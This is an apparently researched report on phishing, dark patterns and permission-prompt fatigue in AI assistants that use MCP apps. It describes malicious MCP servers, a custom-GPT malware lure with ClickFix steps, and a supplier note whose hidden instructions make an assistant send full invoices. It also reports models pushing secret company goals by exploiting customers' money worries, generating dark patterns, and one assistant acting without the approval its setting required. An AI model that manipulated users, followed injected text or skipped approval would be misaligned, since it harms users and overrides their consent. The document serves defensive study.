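MCP can make consent phishing easier because some services register apps without checking who is behind them. Google normally asks a developer for a company name, a domain, contact details and links to legal documents before an app can request access to Google accounts. Repeating that process for every assistant and every service would be impractical, so some services, including Atlassian and Notion, let any program register automatically. The program sends a name and, optionally, a logo, and receives its credentials immediately. If the service bans a malicious app, the attacker can register another one right away.

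hi120ki concludes that neither the service nor the user can fully block consent phishing. This may be a little too gloomy, because the service still decides what a token can do. It could bar automatically registered apps from transferring money or changing passwords, for example, and the blog post recommends limits of this kind. The post also suggests watching where the service sends people after they approve. For MCP this is usually an address on the user's own computer, so an outside address is suspicious. That clue is less useful for assistants that run on the web, since honest ones use outside addresses too.

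When hi120ki wrote the post, MCP's maintainers were already moving towards a method in which each app publishes a description of itself on a website. Under this method, an attacker needs a domain name, and a service can block domains that have caused trouble. Domain names are cheap, so this will stop careless attackers more than determined ones.

### When one user tricks another

In the attacks described so far, the server or the app is dishonest. The Model Context Protocol specification describes another case, in which the server is honest and one of its users, Alice, attacks a victim, Bob.

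Suppose Alice and Bob work at the same company and both use a scheduling server. Alice asks her assistant to connect her calendar. The server creates a link to the calendar service's login page, and Alice's host shows her the address and asks for her consent, as the rules require. Alice then sends the link to Bob without opening it, and tells him that his calendar needs reconnecting.

Bob opens the link, signs in, and approves. The calendar service notifies the scheduling server that the request has succeeded. The server has recorded that Alice made the request, so it stores the token for Bob's calendar under Alice's name. Alice's assistant can now use Bob's calendar.

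Bob could have checked both the address and the consent screen and still been fooled, because the address belongs to the real calendar service and the consent screen names a scheduling company he already uses. His own host can't help him, because the link came in a message from Alice and never passed through the host.

Only the server can prevent this, and the specification requires it to check that the person who opens the link is the one who requested it. One way is to send people first to a page on the server's own site, which checks who is logged in and passes them on to the calendar service only if they made the request. In this example, the page would not pass Bob on, because Alice made the request.

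This rule for servers should work fairly well. An honest company doesn't want its users to break into each other's accounts, so it has a strong reason to comply. The remaining risk is that a small developer gets the check wrong or doesn't know about it.

### Attacks that researchers have built

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, identified twelve categories of attack that a malicious server could carry out. They built working examples of each and tested them on several combinations of hosts and language models. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a server on a public site under an appealing name, and a well-meaning user installs it. The researchers assume that the host and the model are honest and that the host works correctly.

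Many of the attacks are break-ins, such as running harmful code on the user's computer, but others are deceptions. A server's answer can contain a phishing message or false information, and one tool can pose as another. In one example, the assistant can choose between two PayPal servers, the real `paypal-mcp-server` and the attacker's `official-paypal-server`. The word "official" can be enough to make the model choose the attacker's server. Such a name also weakens the rule that a host must make clear which server is making a request, because a host that follows the rule by displaying the server's own name would show the user the word "official".

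The attacks worked even against advanced hosts and models. How well they worked depended on the host's design, the model's safety training and how alert the user was. An attacker could also produce large numbers of malicious servers at almost no cost, and existing scanning tools did not detect them reliably.

These results come from servers that people install from open sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish. An attacker who wants to appear in ChatGPT's directory also has to get past OpenAI's review. The study came out before MCP Apps, so none of its categories covers a web page inside the conversation. The study is good evidence that a server can deceive people and models with text. A view gives an attacker more control over what the user sees, but the study did not measure how much that helps the attacker.

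The security company Eye Security examined whether attackers could use canvases, a ChatGPT feature that can display web pages built from code, for phishing. Its researchers treated this as hypothetical because they knew of no real cases.

### Attacks that criminals have used

By June 2026, there had been a real attack very close to the one Eye Security had imagined. Attackers used ChatGPT's ability to display code to build a web page inside a shared chat, which anyone with the link can open. The page looked like a ChatGPT outage notice. According to Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026), researchers at Push Security found that it was meant to get people to download malware posing as ChatGPT's desktop app.

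Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team also warned in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026) that the fake notice appeared at a genuine chatgpt.com address and that its download button led to a separate site imitating OpenAI's download page. That site showed harmless content to security scanners and malicious content only to its intended victims.

This is the closest known case to a view that imitates its host. The main difference is that the victims opened a link to somebody else's chat, whereas a malicious view would appear inside the user's own chat.

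Criminals had already used shared chats for simpler tricks. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (December 2025) covered a report by the security company Huntress on malicious ChatGPT and Grok conversations that posed as troubleshooting guides. In this type of attack, the chatbot seems to be helping someone install a program, but the instructions include a harmful command for the reader to copy.

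In September 2026, Huntress found a campaign that used a custom GPT. The attackers called theirs "Plus 5.6", which sounds like the name of an OpenAI model. Zorz (2026), in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT*, describes how it worked:

1. Someone searches Google for "chatgpt" and clicks a sponsored result at the top.
2. The link opens the custom GPT on the real chatgpt.com.
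3. The user types a question, and the chatbot replies that the service is unavailable and offers a link to a "Backup Domain".
4. The link opens a page on Google Sites, Google's free website builder. The page imitates a check by Cloudflare, a company whose "are you human?" tests appear on many websites.
5. The page tells the user to copy a command and run it on their computer.
6. The command starts a chain of steps that installs a remote access trojan, a program that lets the attacker control the computer.

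Security researchers call the fifth step ClickFix. The user runs the harmful command, so the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in Windows. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing*, adds that the chatbot gave essentially the same reply whatever people typed. The trojan could search files, watch the screen, and use the webcam and microphone.

OpenAI reportedly removed the first chatbot on 25 September, and two days later the researchers found a second one. When Zorz checked it for an article on 29 September, it was still online but no longer led to the fake check.

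Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents involving the Google Sites page but could trace only two of them to a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the page in some other way, or the evidence of how they got there may be gone. Huntress counts only the incidents it handled, so the true number of victims could be much higher.

Checking the address bar did not help users. It correctly showed chatgpt.com, because OpenAI's site was hosting the page, but an outsider had written the instructions behind the replies. The same was true of the fake outage notice in June. An address identifies the site that serves a page, but when that site displays other people's material, the threat may come from whoever wrote the material.

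In both campaigns, the attackers used ChatGPT to win people's trust and then sent them elsewhere for the harmful part. Neither campaign needed a password box in the chat. If attackers do the same with views, a card's links may be more dangerous than its forms, which would make the missing consent requirement for links a more serious problem.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a criminal campaign that used an MCP Apps view. This may be because views are new, or because easier methods still work. The attackers behind the fake outage notice and "Plus 5.6" only needed people to click a link, and did not have to get an app into a directory or persuade anyone to connect it.

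Such attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Security companies know how to find the traces a trojan leaves, but a password typed into a hotel card can be sent out through an ordinary tool call that looks much like a search for rooms. If the thief uses the password weeks later, the victim may not remember the card.

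## Dark patterns in embedded and generated interfaces

A booking company that uses dark patterns can be honest about who it is, unlike a phisher. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, and researchers have been sorting dark patterns into types ever since.

### How researchers classify them

Brignull took his examples from shopping and travel sites, mainly to warn people. One of his types of dark pattern, confirmshaming, is wording a refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it, as in "No thanks, I don't like saving money".

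In 2018, Gray and colleagues grouped the known types of dark patterns into five strategies. Nagging repeats the same request. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. Sneaking hides or delays information. Interface interference makes some choices stand out over others. Forced action makes people do something extra to get what they came for.

Gray and colleagues merged several earlier lists into a 2024 ontology of 64 types of dark pattern on three levels. They made nagging a kind of forced action and added social engineering to the top level. They use "social engineering" for any use of social pressure or common biases, so their term is broader than the one in the MCP Apps specification, which refers to fraud. For example, they class a countdown timer as a form of urgency, which is a form of social engineering.

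Lists of dark patterns keep growing. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) gathered 68 types from 113 publications, and *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024) criticized "an endless cycle of splitting and joining" in such taxonomies.

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) described designs by five attributes. A design is asymmetric if it makes one choice easier to see or take than another, covert if it steers people in a way they don't notice, deceptive if it creates a false belief, information-hiding if it hides or delays something people need to know, and restrictive if it takes choices away. Later work added a sixth attribute, disparate treatment, for designs that put some users at a disadvantage to others. These attributes are probably more useful than a list of named patterns for judging AI assistants, because a new kind of interface can mislead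 people in ways that nobody has named yet.

### Six patterns in a hotel card

Suppose the user has asked for a room in Lisbon under €150, and the card offers one at €140.

**Preselected options.** The card has a box marked "Travel protection, €18" that is already ticked. Many people leave defaults alone out of inertia. Mathur and colleagues found a British electronics shop that added insurance to the basket whenever someone bought a laptop.

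**Unequal buttons.** "Reserve with breakfast" is a large blue button, and "Room only" is a line of small grey text below it. Both choices are available, but someone in a hurry will press the one they see first.

**Hidden costs.** A €22 cleaning fee appears after the user has typed in their name and card number. They may pay it rather than start again because they have already put in the effort. One flower shop in the 2019 study added $2.99 for "Care & Handling" just before the customer confirmed the order.

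A timer creates **false urgency** if it says that a price will last another ten minutes but restarts whenever the user reopens the chat. People value scarce things more, and a deadline discourages them from comparing prices. If the price really does end in ten minutes, the timer gives them useful information.

A company is **nagging** users if it invites them to join its loyalty scheme every time they search. They have to refuse each time, and accepting once is enough to enroll them.

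**Obstruction.** Booking takes one press, but cancelling means phoning the hotel during office hours in Portugal.

### How common they are

Mathur and colleagues built a program that imitated a shopper. It opened product pages, added products to the basket and proceeded towards checkout, saving text along the way. It covered about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites. Software then grouped similar pieces of text so that the researchers could search them for dark patterns.

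"Dark Patterns at Scale", a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of those studied. Popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common types were low-stock messages (632 instances) and countdown timers (393). The researchers also revisited the changing messages every four hours for five days, and concluded that 183 sites used deceptive ones. They traced some of the patterns to 22 outside companies that supply them ready-made, so a shop could get a dark pattern by installing a sales tool.

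The true share was higher than 11.1%, because the program analyzed only text and could not detect a pale grey "decline" button. It also reached the checkout on only 66 of 100 test pages, which may be why it found just five cases of hidden costs. The figure is for shops in 2018 and 2019, and nobody seems to have done a comparable count of the views in an assistant's directory.

### How well they work

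Luguri and Strahilevitz ran the best-known experiments on dark patterns (*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, 2021). In the first, they recruited nearly 2,000 American adults to fill in a survey about privacy. The survey was a pretext. When participants finished it, they were offered an identity-theft protection plan that they believed they would have to pay for.

The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern that recommended accepting and required extra steps to decline. The third group saw an aggressive version and had to sit through more screens before they could decline. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and charged nobody.

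In the control group, 11% accepted the plan. Strahilevitz (2022) later told California's privacy regulator that 26% of people shown the mild version accepted it, as did 42% of those shown the aggressive one. Counting people who quit the survey as refusals lowers these rates to 25% and 37%. Only the aggressive version annoyed people, so a company that wants repeat customers might well prefer the mild one.

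In a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the patterns separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, and the price of the protection plan made little difference. Messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sign-ups. This is surprising because low-stock messages and timers were the patterns Mathur and colleagues found most often. Shops may use them because they are easy to add. The messages and timers may also work better for products that can sell out, such as hotel rooms, than for a protection plan.

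In later experiments, too, the effort needed to choose an option mattered more than its appearance. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that varied the design of cookie notices as they browsed normally. Hiding the other options behind one more click had the largest effect, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. If this also holds for cards, leaving out the "no" button is a bigger problem than making it grey.

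In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested dark patterns in the privacy settings of a video-streaming site. Obstruction, preselection and confusing wording worked even on people the researchers had told to protect their privacy as much as possible. Nagging was effective too. These results are evidence against the argument, made by some critics of regulation, that people who care about a choice will protect themselves.

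None of these experiments took place inside an assistant. They also asked people to accept something they had not come for, whereas a person looking at a hotel card wants a room. Dark patterns in a card would therefore mostly affect which room people choose and which extras they pay for, and the size of that effect could be quite different from what the experiments measured.

### Small cards and short lists

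OpenAI's design rules limit how much a company can show the user. A card should have no more than two main buttons. A carousel, which is a row of items to swipe through, should show three to eight items, each with at most three lines of details and one button.

A three-line hotel listing has room for the price, location and guest rating, but not for the city tax or the cancellation terms. A company could leave out the unwelcome facts and truthfully say that it was following the guidelines. An honest company also has to decide what to drop.

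The same rules make some dark patterns harder to build. A card should not contain several pages, so making users go through four screens to refuse would break the guidelines unless the company moved the process to a full-screen view.

A short list also lets the company choose which rooms the user sees. If the server has two hundred rooms and returns five, the user may never learn about the other 195. Being first among the five seems to matter much less, according to an experiment with 2,012 regular ebook readers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

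### The model's words beside the seller's button

In that experiment, each participant picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had marked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

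| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

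The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, so neither the chat format nor the top position had much effect by itself. The large effect came from what the model wrote. Labels hardly helped. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could also be chance, even though the researchers had warned this group that the chatbot would promote some products.

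Making the other books sound less appealing seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored ones. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly and briefly. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not control which tactics the model used, but it suggests that a user watching for exaggerated praise would miss the tactics most closely linked to sponsored choices.

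*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes these tactics from older dark patterns, which work through menus and layouts. A model can steer users through the advice itself, in a friendly or expert voice. A browser extension could highlight a ticked box, but it would have trouble flagging an option that the model had described without enthusiasm.

People do not always go along with the model, though. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants went along with a flattering chatbot at 77% of decision points and flagged the flattery at 4%. When the chatbot favoured a brand, they went along 29.3% of the time, possibly because it named both alternatives, so they could compare them. Participants who trusted AI more complied somewhat more.

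These results only partly apply to a hotel card, because Salvi and colleagues told the model to sell, whereas a company that connects a server to ChatGPT cannot write ChatGPT's instructions. It can write the tool descriptions and the data that the model reads. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Preventing Incentive Leakage in ChatGPT App Integrations*, lists some ways this could unintentionally bias advice, such as returning rooms in the company's preferred order or marking one as the default. A server could also send two paragraphs about one hotel and a single line about the others, which might lead the model to produce the same flat descriptions that worked so well in the experiment. The experiment did not measure how strongly models respond to this sort of slant, and its 61.2% figure is best read as the result when the seller controls the model completely.

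### What the company knows about the user

A connected app can receive parts of the conversation, so its card can also respond to things people would never type into a hotel's search box.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would take advantage of such information in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, and first recorded which option a model recommended with no company goal. They then gave the model a secret company goal of promoting the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it replied that the voucher was the better choice *because* money was tight.

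Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's secret goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The researchers measured this by comparing customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue. In the nine open-source models, the secret goal increased exploitation of customers short of money by 10.4 percentage points more than it did for the others. For anxious customers, the figure was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little were exploited slightly less than those who said they were well informed.

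Models differed widely in how often they pushed the goal, from at most 2.1% of replies for GPT-6.1-sol to 31.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to use money worries against people who had them, while the newest Gemini model in the test was more likely to, by 21.6 points. This suggests that training can largely remove the behaviour, but that newer models are not necessarily safer.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests less near-term danger. It found that rates of manipulation vary widely with the task and the instructions, and that the highest rates require prompts that openly permit manipulation, which real products seldom have. However, the basic instruction from Jiang and colleagues was a single sentence telling the model to get the customer to choose an option, which a sales manager could plausibly write.

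The two studies measured what models write, not whether it succeeds in manipulating people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which had 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people poorly predicts how well it succeeds.

Jiang and colleagues' study concerns a chat assistant on a company's own website, where the company writes the instructions. Custom GPTs are similar, because their makers also write instructions. A booking company that shows hotel cards in ChatGPT doesn't write ChatGPT's instructions, but it could run a model on its own server to write the text of each card. If ChatGPT passes on that the user is anxious about finding a room tonight, the model could write "Relax, this one is yours if you book now" on a card that only that user sees. A reviewer testing the app with an ordinary request would never see the message.

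### Defaults that the server fills in

Preselected options can also appear in the forms that a host displays during elicitation. The Model Context Protocol lets a server supply a default value for a field, and a host that supports defaults should fill it in before showing the form. This saves users from retyping details they have already given, such as "two adults, Friday to Sunday".

But a server can use the same feature to send a yes-or-no field labelled "Add flexible cancellation (€24)" with the answer already set to yes. The host then draws the ticked box in its own style. On the hotel's website, a customer might suspect that the hotel had ticked the box. If they see it in a form that ChatGPT drew, alongside the dates they just gave it, they could reasonably think that ChatGPT chose flexible cancellation for them.

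The user can still untick the box, but the evidence on preselection suggests many won't. A host could fill in only the values that came from the user's words and leave blank anything that costs money. It would sometimes get this wrong, but the user could fix an unnecessary blank with one click.

Users may not see some defaults. When the model calls a booking tool, it fills in the tool's inputs, and a company could make "insurance included" the default value for one of them. Unless the card or a confirmation screen mentions the insurance, the user may not find out about it until the bill arrives.

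### Interfaces that models write

Models also increasingly write the interfaces themselves. A developer may ask a model to build a hotel card, for example, and ChatGPT now builds its own calculators and comparisons for users. Models learned web design from existing websites, including those with countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes, so they may reproduce these dark patterns without being asked.

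In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to make pages for an imaginary shoe shop. Each person first asked for a plain product page or checkout, then asked twice for changes that would sell more shoes or get more newsletter sign-ups. They made these requests in neutral language, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". The researchers excluded sessions in which people asked for particular design tricks.

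Fourteen of the 20 first pages had no dark patterns. After the two requests, every page had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The patterns included invented customer reviews, fake discounts and low-stock messages. ChatGPT often explained that it was using urgency or "psychological triggers", but it gave only one caution in the 20 conversations, a mild one about a newsletter box it had suggested ticking in advance. The researchers also gave some of the same requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude produced two to six patterns per page and Gemini produced at most two, though Gemini's pages were also cruder.

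Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Deception at Scale*. They had four models write 1,080 shop interface components, such as baskets, search panels and cancellation forms. A third of the prompts included no guidance on whose interests to serve, a third listed business goals such as "maximize sales and revenue", and a third listed principles of good usability. Four people trained in design then checked the results against Gray and colleagues' ontology.

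With the neutral prompt, 52.5% of the pieces had at least one dark pattern. The business goals raised this to 68.3%. The usability principles lowered it to 46.7%, but the decrease could be due to chance. Across all prompts, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate (46.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (60.7%), with GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in between.

The neutral figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted. The largest group, with 226 instances, was the use of colour to encourage action, such as a red "Buy" button, which many designers would call ordinary. Chen and colleagues also prompted each model for an explanation of its design, and counted some patterns based on that explanation. For example, a sign-up box looks harmless until the explanation shows that it cannot be closed and appears when a customer tries to pay.

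The rate also varied with the task. All 72 banners advertising deals had a dark pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, but only 5.6% of search panels and 6.9% of order-tracking pages did. A comparison table that ChatGPT builds for a user is more like a search panel than a banner, so the risk may be low. A developer's request for a card that "converts well" is much closer to the business prompt.

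Chen and colleagues compared models with the human designs in the 2019 crawl and found that the models relied more on visual emphasis. This finding is doubtful because the crawl covered only text and would have missed most visual tricks.

A follow-up with two of the models tested prompts meant to reduce dark patterns. A prompt listing human values, such as informed consent and privacy, lowered the rate most, from 54.2% to 38.9%. However, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant, and most of the improvement came from Gemini, while DeepSeek barely changed.

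All of these models are now old. Rates for current models could be far lower or no lower, given how much GPT models changed between generations in Jiang and colleagues' test. In a June 2026 proposal, *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, Lin plans to have three kinds of interface-building tools produce 600 designs under neutral, business, creative and deliberately manipulative prompts, but there are no results yet.

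### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Researchers mostly accept the obvious objection to much of this work, that persuasion is a normal part of selling. Mathur and colleagues say that most features that encourage impulse buying, such as a returns policy or several photos of a product, are not dark patterns. These features may increase sales, but they do not undermine the customer's ability to decide. Jiang and colleagues likewise distinguish a reply that pushes an option on its merits from one that uses the customer's troubles to push it. Explaining the costs to someone short of money is acceptable, and so is expressing sympathy.

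The second distinction is difficult to apply. When two people labelled 300 of the replies by hand, they agreed closely on whether a reply was pushing an option (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether it was exploiting the customer (0.69). The sentence "since money is tight, take the cheaper room" is good advice if the cheaper room suits the user, even if it is also the one the hotel wants to fill. Jiang and colleagues avoided such cases by always giving the model a goal that it would not have recommended by itself, but a host judging real cards would face them constantly.

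Researchers also disagree about whether a dark pattern requires intent. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them. Mathur and colleagues' definition depends on whether the design leads people to decisions they might not make if fully informed. A fake countdown that a model added and no developer noticed may not be a dark pattern under the first definition, but it is under the second. Even under the second definition, intent may still matter for deciding whom to punish.

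Ordinary people don't agree on what is acceptable either. Krauß and colleagues asked participants how they felt about the morality of the pages they had just made. Nine were positive, five neutral and six negative. One of the nine thought it was legitimate to favour the shop's own shoe, but noted that the reviews on the page were made up.

In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that deception is moving into default settings and everyday suggestions, where people get used to it. They worry that looking for tricks is therefore the wrong focus. This is plausible, but the idea could cover nearly any helpful suggestion, and a host could not enforce a rule that broad.

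Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded did so about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. This is the hardest case for critics of persuasion, because most of these participants apparently did not regret their choice, which leaves open what harm the chatbot had done.

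One answer is that they still made their choice believing that a sales pitch was impartial advice. The sponsored books were also selected at random, so they were as good as the others on average, whereas a hotel may pay for promotion because its rooms are hard to sell. People may also mind a slightly unsuitable ebook less than a non-refundable week in a noisy hotel room.

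## Permission prompts and consent fatigue

Assistants try to prevent many of these problems by asking the user before something important happens. This only helps if the user reads and understands the question, and a single task can involve many questions.

### Seventeen questions for one trip

Suppose someone wants to book a weekend in Lisbon through three apps they have never used, from an airline, a hotel company and a calendar service. The table shows how many things they might have to agree to if the host prompts them about everything.

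| Type of consent | What the user allows | In this trip | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting an app | The assistant may use the app and send it relevant parts of the conversation | Airline, hotel, calendar | 3 |
| Granting account access | The assistant may use the person's account with that company | Frequent-flyer account, hotel account, calendar account | 3 |
| Approving a tool call | The assistant may carry out one action | Read the calendar, search flights, search rooms, hold a seat, hold a room, add two calendar entries | 7 |
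| Answering a form | The company receives the answers | Passenger details, room preferences | 2 |
| Opening a link | The browser opens an outside page | Airline checkout, hotel checkout | 2 |

That makes 17 decisions for one weekend. The next trip would take 11, because the user has already connected the apps and accounts.

Some of these decisions matter far more than others. For example, access to a calendar may last for months, while a flight search commits the user to nothing. But many of them appear as a similar small box with an app's name and a button for yes.

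The number of permission prompts a user sees depends on the host. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested several assistants in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve any in advance. Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Even under "Needs approval", where a user would reasonably expect a prompt every time, it once created an email draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request.

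### What repetition does to attention

In habituation, people notice less of a permission prompt after seeing it many times, without deciding to ignore it. Consent fatigue is closer to giving up, because weighing every request takes more effort than it seems worth.

People can bring these habits to a dialog they have never seen before. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more often people blindly accepted it. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, lowered the rate of consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would raise it. Unfamiliar wording may have made people stop and think, but Böhme and Köpsell could infer this only from how long people took and whether they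 opened the help page.

Phone permissions had similar problems. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installing it. Only 17% of the people in each group paid attention to the list, and 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

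Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation more directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people became less likely to heed permission warnings when they installed phone apps. Warnings that kept changing in appearance held attention better in both experiments.

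People heed some security warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined over 25 million warnings shown to real Firefox and Chrome users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate, but 70.2% of Chrome's. Because both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem, the gap suggests that a warning's design greatly affects whether people heed it.

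Alerting people to danger is harder with a permission prompt than with a malware warning, which is rare and usually means that something is wrong. Permission prompts usually appear when everything is fine, so people learn from experience that clicking "Allow" is safe.

### Cookie banners

Requests from a hotel company are more like cookie banners than browser malware warnings, because a website often gains when a visitor agrees to its banner, while a browser maker gains nothing when a user ignores a warning.

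In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notices that 82,890 visitors saw on a German shopping site over four months. In a test of position with 14,135 of these visitors, people interacted most with notices at the lower left of the screen. Visitors were also more willing to accept tracking when given a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

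Making refusal harder has a large effect on consent. In a 2020 experiment that used a browser plug-in to show 40 people eight consent notice designs, leaving the reject button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but other research points the same way. *Cookie Disclaimers* (Berens, Dietmann and colleagues, 2022) found that showing "reject" as a link instead of a button had by far the largest effect of the designs tested. In Farronato and colleagues' browser-extension experiment, people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns.

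An assistant has an advantage when the host draws the permission prompt, because the company asking for consent cannot shrink or remove the "no" button. The company can still do this inside its own view, where a request to "share your trip details with partners" could work like a bad cookie banner.

The German results also suggest that a host will probably get more agreement by asking one question about a whole app than by asking separately about location, memories and calendar. Separate questions give the user more control, but they would also raise the number of decisions in the Lisbon trip well above 17.

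### How often people approve

The best published figures on AI tools come from programming assistants, which ask before they run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

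A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading permission prompts, because most requests are harmless. Software doesn't get fatigued, yet Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its programming assistant Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

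Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers, who knew the work only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation. But habituation explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, not understood the commands, or cared less because the project wasn't their own. Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be useful.

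The same users can be much more critical of other requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people evidently read a question when they care about the answer.

The results are less bleak outside programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including a trip to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Of the 34, 12 approved $12 of travel insurance that wasn't part of the task, and 11 approved a $25 lounge pass.

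Participants in Yan's study may have done better than the coding testers partly because the prompts described each action in plain language. The session was also short, and the actions were less dangerous. Even so, a third of the participants approved an unrequested purchase within a few minutes, well before a normal day's prompts could have tired them.

Many people eventually stop the prompts altogether. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people who used AI agents. Only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared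 with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped checking each step and instead watched the work as a whole. That is a sensible way to supervise code, which users can usually restore, but it is less suitable for purchases they can't undo, such as a non-refundable hotel room.

### What the dialog leaves out

Careful readers can also approve the wrong thing, because a dialog may not show important details. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and the programming assistant Cline that included every detail of a tool call, but on lines so long that users had to scroll sideways to read them in full. In the researchers' demonstration, the visible part looked ordinary, while stolen login details were out of sight to the right. In a hotel booking, the same layout could show the dates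 and the price but hide "non-refundable".

An approval prompt can show the full command and still be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Short commands could be as unhelpful as long ones, since a command that runs a script doesn't show what is in the script.

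Sometimes a permission prompt omits an important fact from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the prompt reveals that the file contains the full invoices.

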